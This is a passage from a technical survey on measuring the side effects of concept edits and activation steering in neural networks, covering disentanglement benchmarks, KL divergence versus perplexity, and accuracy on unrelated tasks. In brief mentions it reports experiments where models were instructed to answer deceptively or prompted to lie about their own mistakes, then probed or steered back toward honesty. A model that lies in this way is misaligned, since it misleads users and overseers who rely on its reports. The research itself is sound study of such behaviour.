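MDAS did best overall. In the city columns, DAS changed the target answer as intended 73% of the time but left only 51% of the other answers intact. Multi-task training raised the share left intact to 90% but lowered the success rate on the target answer to 57%, so the gain on cities came entirely from changing fewer of the other answers.

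With new verbs, MDAS left 90% of the other answers intact but produced the intended change only 9% of the time. Its Disentangle score of 49.5% is roughly what an edit that did nothing would get, and slightly below the 51.8% for DAS. The result was similar when MDAS edited the language of cities and the questions had new wordings, with Iso at 90% and Cause at only 20%.

Features with more directions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, much as stronger edits do. Iso also varied with depth. When MDAS edited a city's country, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

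Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) on two newer models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, using the continent, country and language of cities. Half the questions were about the edited attribute and half about another one, and the score was the share the model answered correctly after the swap. DAS again did best. Averaged over layers, it scored 75% for continent on both models, but only 57% to 58% for country and 62% to 63% for language. DAS was trained on the benchmark's own score, so its training presumably rewarded unchanged answers too, as MDAS training does. Features from sparse autoencoders scored 49% to 64%, no better than plain activations, at 53% to 68%.

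Swapping the whole hidden state averaged between 45% and 53%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that this baseline should fail because the other attributes have to stay unchanged, and a whole-state swap copies all of Tokyo's attributes. It gets questions right when the answer should change and wrong when the answer should stay the same. MIB's single percentage doesn't show whether an edit changed too much, as this one does, or too little.

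### Choosing which answers should stay the same

Suppose an edit changes the country of Paris from France to Japan, and the model is then asked which continent Paris is in. A city's country determines its continent, so "Asia" is arguably the correct answer. RAVEL counts that answer as a side effect, and a perfect Iso score requires the model to still answer "Europe".

The choice of which attributes to list can move Iso from 0 to 1. For example, an edit might always change the country answer, always change the continent answer to match, and never change the answers about the other four attributes. Iso is 0.8 if all five non-target attributes are on the list. It is 1 if the evaluator accepts the new continent as a correct consequence and takes it off the list, and 0 if continent is the only attribute on the list.

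The right list of attributes to hold fixed depends on the purpose of the edit. An experimenter who wants to know whether the network stores country and continent separately has good reason to require that the continent stay the same when the country is edited. Someone correcting a model's mistake about a city would consider the edit incomplete unless the continent changed too. Editing the continent instead is also awkward, because a Paris in Asia can hardly remain in France, yet the new continent doesn't determine the new country.

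The form of an answer can also link attributes. Many timezone names, such as "Asia/Shanghai", begin with the continent. Editing the continent feature that DAS found also changed the timezone answer 62% of the time, and some of those edits presumably just changed the first word of the timezone to match the new continent.

Latitude and longitude are easier to judge because neither determines the other, so a change in one after an edit to the other is clearly a side effect. Yet they were among the hardest pairs to separate, as were country and language, and all five supervised methods had trouble with these pairs. Huang and colleagues describe the resulting changes as seemingly unavoidable. But an unavoidable change can still be wrong, and an evaluator who drops longitude from the list because no method can protect it hides a real side effect.

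Some studies use much shorter lists. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which edits the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B, lists only continent and timezone as the answers to protect. Leaving out country is defensible, since a new language often goes with a new country, but it means an edit could change the country answer without lowering its score.

The safeguard is to declare the list, and the required answers, before making the edit. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, propose a format for this. The investigator writes down the possible answers and a rule for what the edited model should do with them. For entity-attribute questions like RAVEL's, the rule is

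$$\tau = \gamma\, q(s) + (1-\gamma)\, q(b)$$

Here $q(b)$ contains the probabilities that the unedited model gives to the listed answers, rescaled to add up to 1, and $q(s)$ contains the same for the input that supplies the new value. The switch $\gamma$ is 1 if the question concerns the target attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and $\tau$ is the result the edited model should produce. The investigator can also replace this rule with a table of required results, which can specify that some answers must change together.

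Under this rule, an answer is unchanged if it matches the model's own earlier answer, whereas Iso compares the new answer with the correct one. The two measures hardly differ for a model that answered 97% of the city questions correctly before the edit. They can differ a lot for a weaker model, because an old mistake that the edit leaves in place is not a side effect, but Iso still counts it as wrong.

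The evaluator also has to choose pairs of entities that differ in the attribute under test. If the new values for Paris come from Lyon, the model will still answer "French" when asked about language, no matter how much information about language the feature carries.

### When probes and answers disagree

An edit with better selectivity can still be the one that changes the model's answer, because a probe reading varies continuously while an answer either changes or doesn't. Suppose that in the two-probe example the model answers "yes" whenever the second concept's reading is above 0.5. The shortest edit has a selectivity of 0.54 and would leave the answer at "yes". An edit that lowered the reading from 0.55 to 0.45 would have a much better selectivity of 0.82 but would flip the answer.

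In that case the probe and the model at least use the same quantity. When they rely on different directions, an edit can change the probe's output without changing the model's answer, or the reverse.

RAVEL's results show signs of both gaps, though for target attributes rather than side effects. At layer 7 of Llama2-7B, linear probes gave the right biological category for 90% of new objects, but swapping the directions that RLAP found at that layer changed the category answer as intended only 31% of the time. For the past tense of new verbs, the probes were right 0% of the time, because nearly every verb has its own past tense and a classifier can't output a label that wasn't in its training data. Yet swapping RLAP's directions produced the other verb's past tense 87% of the time.

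Features that look separate at the layer of the edit can also have overlapping effects in later layers. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and found that most sparse autoencoder features predicted only one of these concepts. They then steered the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past tense" or "science". Each feature's score was the shift in its own value divided by the total shift in the values of the other concepts. The average score ran from 0.25 to 0.84 across three kinds of autoencoder and two models. The total covers up to nine values, so at 0.25 each of the others moved, on average, roughly half as much as the target. They measured these shifts with probes on the model's final layer, as a stand-in for its output, so the ratios don't measure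 how many answers would have changed.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured a probe and the model's answers under the same edits. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A linear probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for that layer by how closely each feature's direction lines up with the probe's weights. They also ranked them by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" logits is to each feature's activation. The top-16 lists shared only 2 features, and the top-200 lists shared 22.

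They then removed sets of 16 features from the hidden state and recorded how often the answer flipped and how far the probe's output moved relative to its original value. "Shared" features rank high on both lists. The learned mask is a set of features chosen to reproduce the probe's output, which depends on how strongly each feature fires as well as its direction. The figures are averages over five runs of 600 statements each.

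| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest answer sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe moved the probe's output more than three times as far as removing the shared features did, but flipped only half as many of the model's answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference in flips, since the probe-aligned features made up 13.9% of the hidden state's length and the shared features only 5.7%. The model always gave a valid "True" or "False", so a general breakdown doesn't explain the flips either.

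Tiwari and colleagues go further and write that the shift in the probe's output runs opposite to behaviour. Their figures don't support that as a general rule. The learned mask moved both measures most, the random features moved both least, and the correlation between the two columns across the five sets is about 0.8. Five points can't establish a trend, but they suggest that the probe roughly tracks changes in the model's answers, though it can rank two edits in the wrong order.

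The contrast was also weaker in a stricter test. The researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, and this time they excluded from the probe-aligned set any feature that also ranked high for answer sensitivity. Removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The random sets had as many features as the others, but removing 16 features at random probably removes almost nothing, because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text. Removing the random sets barely changed the model's output probabilities.

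An edit can also shift the model's preference without changing its answer. In a separate run on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so the edit pushed the model towards "False" regardless of the facts. In a breakdown by topic, no answers changed in two of the twelve categories. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model's preference there was too strong for a small edit to overcome. A count of changed answers would show no effect in those categories, even if the edit had also pushed the model towards "False" there.

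The study covers one main task on one model, layer and autoencoder. Its probe also measures the edited concept, truth, rather than a concept the edit should leave unchanged. Applying its result to side effects is therefore an extrapolation, though a natural one.

To show that probe readings predict changed answers, researchers would have to measure both on the same non-target attributes. They could apply many edits to RAVEL's cities with several methods, recording after each edit how far the reading of a validation probe for language had shifted and whether the model's answer about language had changed. On new cities, the shift would have to predict changed answers better than the size of the edit and the model's original confidence do. A cutoff for the shift chosen with one editing method would also have to work for the others. Answers would have to change very rarely when the shift was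 below the cutoff, because an evaluator who uses only probes must be able to take a small shift to mean that the answer hasn't changed. If probes met these requirements for only some attributes, evaluators could use them for those attributes and would have to question the model directly about the rest.

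## Third view: predictions on unrelated inputs should barely move

On the third view, an edit is specific if it barely changes the model's predictions on inputs unrelated to the target concept. A prediction here means the full list of output probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an image classifier gives one to every class. The evaluator runs the model on the same input with and without the edit and compares the two lists.

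Probes need labels for each non-target concept, and RAVEL needs a list of attributes. This test needs only inputs, so it can pick up side effects that nobody thought to look for. Evaluators usually check a few hand-picked metrics, which are hard to choose well (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026). That study measured how steering one behaviour affected others, for 67 behaviours in three language models. The similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so evaluators can't rely on similarity to the target's direction to choose which concepts to check.

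Comparing probabilities also reveals shifts that are too small to change the top answer. If an edit lowers the probability of "French" from 0.90 to 0.55, "French" is still the top answer and RAVEL would count it as unchanged. But a model that samples its answers would now output something else 45% of the time instead of 10%.

### Unrelated inputs are usually still edited

Steering normally stays on for unrelated inputs too, and *GAPS* (2026) notes that it acts at every step of generation, so the label "unedited", which people sometimes use for these inputs, is misleading. If the evaluator switched the edit off, the two sets of predictions would be identical, and comparing them would not measure the edit's side effects.

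Conditional edits change the model's predictions only on some prompts. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses a second vector to represent the situations in which steering should happen. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains, the method compares this vector with the model's hidden state on the prompt and steers only if their cosine similarity passes a threshold. It checks once, so the steering can stay on for the whole reply. An unrelated prompt that fails the check gets exactly the original predictions, so side effects come only from prompts that pass by mistake. Suppose 2% of unrelated prompts pass, and the predictions on those prompts move by 0.5 on some scale. The average over all unrelated prompts is only 0.01, which hides a large effect on a few users, so an evaluator should report both the share of unrelated prompts that pass and how far the predictions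 on them move.

Inputs that do involve the concept need separate treatment, because the edit is supposed to change the model's predictions on them. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), which trains models to keep their outputs steady under steering, notes that penalizing every change would in theory weaken the intended effect too.

### KL divergence and perplexity

Write $P(w)$ for the probability that the unedited model gives to token $w$, and $Q(w)$ for the probability after the edit. The KL divergence from the original is

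$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in some text, $w_1, \dots, w_T$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log Q(w_t)\Big)$$

The average inside the exponential is the cross-entropy. For a single token, perplexity is just one divided by its probability.

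Suppose only three tokens are possible, and an edit changes their probabilities from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). The divergence is

$$0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.60} + 0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.25} + 0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.15} = 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

whichever token comes next. If the text continues with the first token, perplexity on it rises from 1.43 to 1.67. If it continues with the second, perplexity falls from 5 to 4. So any change in the distribution raises KL, while perplexity responds only to the change on the actual token.

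Over a longer text, rises and falls in perplexity can cancel. Suppose the same shift happens at both positions in a two-token text, and the first candidate token comes next at one position and the second at the other. Perplexity falls from 2.67 to 2.58, so the edit appears to have helped slightly, although it changed the predictions at both positions. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in compressed language models, whose weights have been rounded or removed to save memory. They point out that symmetric noise in the log-probabilities would leave perplexity unchanged however large the noise was. They call perplexity a capability metric and KL a distance metric, and recommend reporting both.

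If the next tokens were drawn from the unedited model's distribution, the average rise in cross-entropy would equal $D(P\,\|\,Q)$. The two differ on human text because the unedited model doesn't predict it perfectly, so an edit can change the predictions and improve them.

The direction of the divergence also matters. $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ grows fastest when the edit takes probability away from tokens the original model thought likely, and $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ grows fastest when the edit gives probability to tokens the original thought very unlikely. If an edit raises one token from 0.0001 to 0.20 and shrinks all the others in proportion, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 0.22 nats but $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 1.34. An edit that makes a target concept appear in unrelated text would produce this kind of change, so evaluators worried about leakage have a reason to compute $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ too. *Steering Without Side Effects* penalizes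 $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ in training, but most published side-effect tests that give a formula use $D(P\,\|\,Q)$.

### Four choices that change the figure

On a fixed text, both versions of the model see the same preceding words at every position, so the comparison is clean and repeatable. In use, however, a model reads its own output, and one odd word can lead to another. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) instead defines the divergence over whole responses, adding up the token-by-token divergences along text that the steered model writes. This is closer to what users experience, but the figure depends on which responses the model happens to produce, and it was hard enough to optimize that the paper used a substitute.

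Studies use "perplexity" for two different measurements. It can measure how well the edited model predicts a fixed text, or how predictable the edited model's own writing is to another model. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* had a GPT-3 model score text steered to be less toxic, and perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8 for one steered model and from 6.3 to 6.7 for another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used the unsteered model as the scorer and counted only the first 50 tokens, to make responses of different lengths comparable. But one of its methods lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths, and a response that became incoherent only after the fiftieth token would still have scored well.

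Two edits can both have a mean divergence of 0.01 nats over 100 tokens, even if one shifts every token's distribution by 0.01 nats and the other shifts a single token's by 1 nat and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The second edit can change the model's top choice at one position at most. The first can change it wherever the top two tokens were nearly tied, though each of those changes is likely to matter less. Because the mean doesn't distinguish these cases, a report should also give a high percentile or the tokens with the largest divergence.

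Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how mean KL relates to changes in the top token, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. For small shifts, the share of positions where the top token changed grew roughly with the square root of the mean KL. For a single model, the multiplier varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 between collections of text. In maths word problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so the top token changed at fewer positions than in ordinary prose with the same mean KL.

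Total variation distance, which Canby and colleagues used for probe readings, avoided most of this problem. In the three-token example, it is 0.10. Its average was close to the share of changed top tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05. When Felicio compared copies across different models and texts, KL was lower for the copy with more changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs, and total variation was lower for that copy in 1.3%. This may not carry over to concept edits, because compression moved the outputs much as random noise would, whereas a steering vector pushes them in a chosen direction.

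A model stuck in a loop writes very predictable text, so its perplexity can be low. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) steered a Qwen model towards formality and divided the perplexity of its text by that of unsteered text. At a strength of 0.4 the ratio was 0.72, an apparent improvement. At 0.6 the completions included long chains of "singular and singularly", yet the ratio was only 1.15, which suggests minor damage. The study discarded text as ruined when the ratio was above 10, so it kept these completions. A second scoring model gave similar results, so the problem was not caused by using the steered model to score its own text.

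Perplexity can also favor repetitive text over well-formed text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives a small set of examples in which a repetitive continuation and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. Evaluators who score generated text should therefore count repetition separately. Computing KL on a fixed human-written text avoids the problem, but only because the edited model doesn't generate any text that could become repetitive.

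### Calibrating an edit for truthfulness

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made an early and influential check of this kind in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They wanted language models to truthfully answer questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained probes on the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, and chose the heads where a probe best separated true answers from false ones. As the model generated each token, they added a direction $\theta$ at each chosen head, scaled by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations along that direction and by a strength $\alpha$.

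They also measured cross-entropy and KL divergence on ordinary web text to set the strength of the edit. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B. The third column combines truthfulness with informativeness because a model could score perfectly on truthfulness alone by declining to answer every question.

| Edit | Strength $\alpha$ | True and informative | True | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
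| None | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random direction | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Probe's weight vector | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Difference of averages, whole heads | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Difference of averages, single activations | 15 | 39.2% | 55.3% | 4.01 | 1.95 |

In the last row, editing individually selected activations instead of whole heads produced the most true answers, but it also raised cross-entropy to 4.01. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 55, compared with about 9 for the unedited model. An evaluator who measured only truthfulness would have chosen the edit that damaged ordinary prediction by far the most.

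The random direction moved the predictions much less than the direction that worked best, at the same $\alpha$. This comparison is rough because $\alpha$ counts standard deviations, which differ between directions. Amnesic probing, an earlier way of testing erasure edits, also uses random directions as a control. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) similarly reports that random vectors left perplexity on Wikipedia text near its baseline, while vectors for suppressing fabricated answers did not. One such vector, derived from the last token of the prompt, gave perplexities of 5.23, 7.28 and 13.85 at strengths of −0.5, −1 and −1.5. A vector for the same behaviour derived from the response gave 7.99, 48.17 and 276 at the same strengths, and it also steered less effectively. Perplexity on unrelated text can therefore help in choosing how to compute a direction as well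 as how strongly to apply it.

Li and colleagues' edit raised cross-entropy on Vicuna, a chat-style model, from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly doubles perplexity, and KL reached 1.41. For comparison, the median KL in Felicio's experiments was 0.108 nats when simple rounding cut a model's weights to 4 bits, although those experiments used different models and texts. The side effects on Vicuna therefore do not seem small, although Li and colleagues describe those on chat-style models as relatively low.

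These figures don't completely isolate side effects, either. The web text was a general sample, so some of it must involve claims whose truth matters, and the edit might be expected to change predictions there. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* tested related and unrelated text separately. It steered GPT-2-XL towards weddings and collected 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words such as "bride" or "married". With the edit on throughout, perplexity fell on sentences about weddings and stayed about the same on unrelated ones. This design is better, although perplexity on the unrelated sentences could also stay steady if predictions changed in ways that cancelled out.

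### The neighbourhood test

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used KL divergence to look for side effects close to the target. They studied edits to a model's weights, which are permanent and are usually meant to change a single fact, but the test works the same way for edits to activations.

One edit inserts the false claim that the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language is English. The existing benchmark checked neighbouring facts, such as Montesquieu's native language, and counted an answer as intact if the model still gave the correct token, "French", a higher probability than the token from the edit, "English". This comparison ignores every other token. In the researchers' illustration, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome also gives a higher score to "Vatican". They therefore added a neighbourhood KL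 score, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ over the whole vocabulary, averaged over the neighbouring prompts.

They also placed the edited fact in front of each question. For example, the prompt stated that Darrieux's mother tongue was English before the question about Montesquieu's. The table shows the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. ROME changes the weights in one layer, MEMIT spreads the change over several, and FT-L is ordinary fine-tuning of one layer with a limit on how far the weights can move.

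| Edit method | Answers intact, plain prompts | Answers intact, edited fact first | KL, plain prompts (×10⁻⁶) | KL, edited fact first (×10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% | – | – |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 3.5 | 18 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 0.9 | 9.9 |

On the plain prompts, all three methods looked nearly harmless. When the edited fact was placed before each prompt, ROME left only 33% of answers intact, compared with 63% for the unedited model on the same prompts. The original accuracy test had missed serious damage, which became visible mainly because the prompts changed. On the new prompts, counting intact answers showed the damage as clearly as KL did.

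KL still has an advantage here, because it always compares the two models on the same prompt. When FT-L was used to edit the smaller GPT-2-medium, the share of intact answers fell from 52% on plain prompts to 21% on prompts with the edited fact in front. The unedited model's share fell almost as far, from 75% to 46%. The KL score was the same for both sets of prompts, so the fall came from the harder prompts rather than a larger effect of the edit.

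The KL scores are puzzlingly small, though. In GPT-J, with the edited fact placed before the prompt, ROME changed the average gap between the probabilities of the correct and edited tokens from 0.11 to −0.12. A standard inequality between KL and total variation implies that a change this large requires a mean divergence of at least 0.026 nats, more than a thousand times the reported 0.000018. The published values are probably averages over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, whereas the KL formula sums over them. If so, ROME's score is about 0.9 nats, which is far more plausible. The ranking of the methods still holds, but these numbers can't safely be compared with KL figures from other studies.

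For concept edits, the result suggests testing the model on unrelated questions in contexts that mention the concept. An evaluator who steers a model towards weddings could mention a wedding in passing and then ask for the capital of Peru. Random web text would contain few such cases, so they would have little effect on the average.

### Side effects as the edit gets stronger

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, tracked several measures at once. ScopeSAE is a sparse autoencoder that, for each token, works on the layer whose hidden state matters most to the prediction, where most designs use one fixed layer. The researchers identified features that were more active on helpful or on harmful replies, then amplified or suppressed them in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used four measures of side effects:

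- the perplexity with the edit divided by the perplexity without it
- the change in entropy, which is how spread out the next-token probabilities are
- the cosine similarity between the final-layer hidden states with and without the edit
- the share of positions where the model's top token stays the same

The third measure uses information from inside the network, like the probes in the first view, but needs no labels. The fourth is the easiest to interpret because it counts the predictions that changed.

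They then doubled the edit strength from 10 to 20 and reported how much each measure worsened. TopK and ReLU are existing designs that use a fixed layer, and RouteSAE learns to choose between layers.

| Measure | ScopeSAE | TopK | RouteSAE | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ratio | 1.60× | 4.34× | 1.98× | 1.67× |
| Entropy change | 1.73× | 1.75× | 1.99× | 2.64× |
| Final-state similarity | 2.08× | 2.15× | 2.52× | 3.04× |
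| Top token unchanged | 1.38× | 1.41× | 1.59× | 1.93× |

ScopeSAE worsened least on every measure, but its lead over TopK was large only on perplexity and tiny on the other three. Measuring perplexity alone would have made TopK look much worse by comparison.

The table is limited evidence of specificity because it gives growth rates without the levels they start from. An edit that changed 20% of top tokens at strength 10 and 28% at strength 20 would score 1.4× and look better than one that went from 1% to 2%, which would score 2×. Similarity and the share of unchanged tokens, in the last two rows, should fall as an edit gets stronger, so their multiples presumably describe how much the drop grew. The inputs also seem to be the same conversations on which the edits were meant to change the model's helpfulness, so some of the movement may be the intended effect.

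### When a shift does no harm

One objection to this approach is that an edit can change the model's predictions without making them worse. For example, shifting probability from "big" to "large" raises the KL divergence, but the change wouldn't matter to a reader.

Zeng and colleagues give a stronger example. Before steering anything, they replaced the model's hidden states with their autoencoder's reconstructions of them. ScopeSAE changed the model's predictions far more than TopK did, with a KL of 495 against 109. (These are probably totals over passages of 512 tokens, which would make them about 1 and 0.2 nats per token.) Yet cross-entropy on real text fell by 0.20 with ScopeSAE and rose by 0.10 with TopK. The method picks the layer using the actual next token, which could give away the answer, but the improvement remained when the researchers used the model's own top prediction instead.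 Retraining part of the autoencoder brought the predictions closer to the original model's, with a KL of 98, but made them worse, with cross-entropy 0.07 above the original.

Felicio found that equal shifts in predictions can also have very different effects on accuracy. On maths problems, two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B produced the same divergence of 0.10 nats and changed nearly the same share of top tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points while the other raised it by 4.8.

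KL therefore measures helpful side effects as well as harmful ones. Both are equally a problem for an experimenter who wants to attribute a changed prediction to the target concept. Someone deploying an edited chatbot has less reason to object to an improvement, though a fall in average cross-entropy doesn't show that predictions improved on every kind of text.

An evaluator can also conclude more from a small divergence than from a large one. In the three-token example, the top token leads by 0.50. Felicio proves that the top token can change only if the total variation distance is at least half the lead, here 0.25, which requires a KL of at least 0.125 nats. The actual KL is 0.023, so the top token at that position did not change. With a KL of 0.5, it might have changed, and the evaluator would have to check which tokens' probabilities had shifted.

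*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* shows how to do that. The researchers took 500 of their documents, about 500,000 tokens, and calculated how much the wedding edit changed the average log-probability of each token that occurred more than 20 times. Most tokens moved little. The ones that rose most were mainly about weddings, and the ones that fell most had no common theme and moved less. If an evaluator ran the same analysis only on unrelated text and wedding words rose most, that would mean the concept was leaking into that text. Shifts among near-synonyms would be of little concern.

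## Fourth view: accuracy on other tasks should hold

An edit is specific in the fourth sense if the model performs other tasks as well as before. The evaluator picks tasks unrelated to the target concept, scores the model on them with and without the edit, and compares the scores. Hidden states and output probabilities may change freely as long as the answers are still right.

This test is useful because it measures what users would lose. Someone deciding whether to deploy a steered chatbot would learn more from a fall from 82% to 66% on exam questions than from a KL divergence of 0.1 nats. Because the questions have correct answers, the test also distinguishes damage from harmless change, which KL couldn't do in Felicio's maths experiments. It is also easy to run, since public benchmarks supply both the questions and the answers.

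### Classifiers edited with correct values

A classifier usually has only one task, so the nearest equivalent is to check whether the edit hurts that task. Laguna and colleagues measured how well the network predicted the label as they replaced more of the predicted concept values with the true ones. This is the most favourable case for an edit, because a real user would sometimes supply a wrong value.

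Editing helped even unprepared networks on the simpler datasets, which included a synthetic dataset, a collection of animal photographs with 85 labelled attributes, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. It did not help the unprepared chest X-ray networks. These networks predicted whether the radiologist had reported any finding, and the concepts were 13 other labels from the reports. The score may have stayed flat because the networks don't rely much on these concepts, or because the edits corrected about as many predictions as they spoiled.

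Correct edits sometimes made predictions worse in post hoc concept bottleneck models. Such a model takes an existing network, adds a layer that predicts the concepts, and trains a new final part to predict the label from those predictions. Laguna and colleagues tested it on synthetic data in which the concepts explained only part of the label. Replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones lowered its performance. On the chest X-rays, the same kind of model improved slightly, stayed the same or got worse.

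Laguna and colleagues think the cause may be *leakage*, in which a concept's predicted value also carries information about something else. Suppose the model gives "fluid in the lungs" a value of 0.62 for one patient and 0.71 for another, and the difference partly reflects an enlarged heart that no concept on the list covers. The final part of the model can learn to use that difference. A doctor who correctly sets both values to 1 erases it, causing collateral damage by making the prediction worse. Giving the model an extra path around the concept layer did not solve the problem.

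### What it costs to make a network editable

Laguna and colleagues also retrained the upper part of their networks to make edits work better. Any accuracy lost through this retraining affects users even if they never make an edit, so an evaluator has to measure it separately from the edits' own side effects.

The researchers used AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the AUROC for the label without any edits.

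| Network | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.879 | 0.789 |
| Retrained for better edits | 0.873 | 0.808 |
| Retrained to predict the concepts too | 0.870 | 0.785 |
| Post hoc concept bottleneck | 0.888 | 0.801 |

On CIFAR-10, retraining for better edits lowered accuracy by 0.006, a small drop but larger than the variation between training runs. On the chest X-rays, it raised accuracy by 0.019. The retraining used labelled images from the validation set, but this extra data can't be the whole explanation for the gain, because retraining on the same images to predict the concepts produced none.

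A report should therefore give scores for the original network, the retrained network without edits, and the retrained network with edits. Suppose these are 0.80, 0.77 and 0.79. Comparing only the last two makes editing look like an improvement of 0.02, although the user would have been better off with the original network.

AUROC also doesn't reflect some side effects, because it depends only on the order in which the network ranks the examples. If an edit raised every patient's score without changing the order, AUROC would stay the same, but a clinic that refers every patient with a score above 0.5 would refer more healthy people.

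### Corrected and newly wrong answers

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly. An edit then corrects 50 of its mistakes but makes it mislabel 30 images it used to get right. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but a report that gives only accuracy would leave out that the edit broke 3.75% of the predictions that were correct before (30 of 800).

Those 30 errors may also all be in one class. If that class has 100 images and the network used to get 90 of them right, its accuracy on the class has dropped from 90% to 60%. In a medical classifier, the edit might have removed 50 false alarms but made the network miss 30 more fractures. Few doctors would consider that an improvement, even though overall accuracy rose by 2 points.

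Evaluators should therefore count newly wrong cases separately from corrected ones, and report both by class. They can do this without new data by comparing the predictions for each image before and after the edit. Someone who wants to attribute every change to the target concept should also count the images whose prediction went from one wrong class to another, because these changes don't affect accuracy.

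Researchers can build the same separation into their choice of test questions. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) steers language models to follow a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. The main test contained only questions on which the unsteered model had ignored the document, so steering could improve the score but hardly lower it. A second test, meant to detect side effects, used questions where the document agreed with the model's knowledge and the model already answered correctly. Steering could hardly improve that score, and any fall in it was damage. The paper describes the side effects of its own method, which edits only a handful of sparse autoencoder features, as relatively small.

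Their main test also shows that some answers change without any edit. The unsteered models scored up to 2.7% on questions chosen because those models had answered them wrong, when the expected score was zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the language model that graded the answers. Before blaming an edit for newly wrong answers, an evaluator should run the unedited model twice and count how many answers change between runs.

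### Running MMLU and GSM8K on a steered model

For language models, the two most familiar tests are MMLU, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The evaluator runs each test with the steering on and compares the score with the unsteered one. The result can depend heavily on how the model has to answer and which tokens the edit covers.

Evaluators commonly run MMLU either by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after the question, or by letting the model write out its reasoning and then looking for its final letter. With the first method, the model predicts the letter from its hidden state at the last token of the prompt. An edit that covers only generated tokens has not acted by then, so the score will be exactly the same as without steering, however strong the edit is. An edit that also covers the prompt changes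 how the model processes the question. With the second method, either kind of edit acts on every word of the reasoning, and an early mistake can make the final answer wrong. The same steering vector could therefore get three different MMLU scores.

The choice of tokens to steer also changes efficacy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* used a malicious system prompt to make Llama-3.3-70B lie about its own mistakes, then tested three steering methods for restoring honesty. Steering all tokens raised the average honesty score from 24 out of 100 to between 62 and 77, while steering only the response raised it to between 38 and 42. A response-only edit may well do less damage, partly because it has a weaker effect overall.

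GSM8K is not multiple choice, so the model always writes out a solution and a program extracts the final number. A strict program accepts the number only in a set format, while a flexible one takes the last number it finds. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) used both and found that a steered 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored much lower with the strict program because it often reached the right answer but did not present it in the expected format. An evaluator with only the strict score would conclude that steering had damaged the model's arithmetic.

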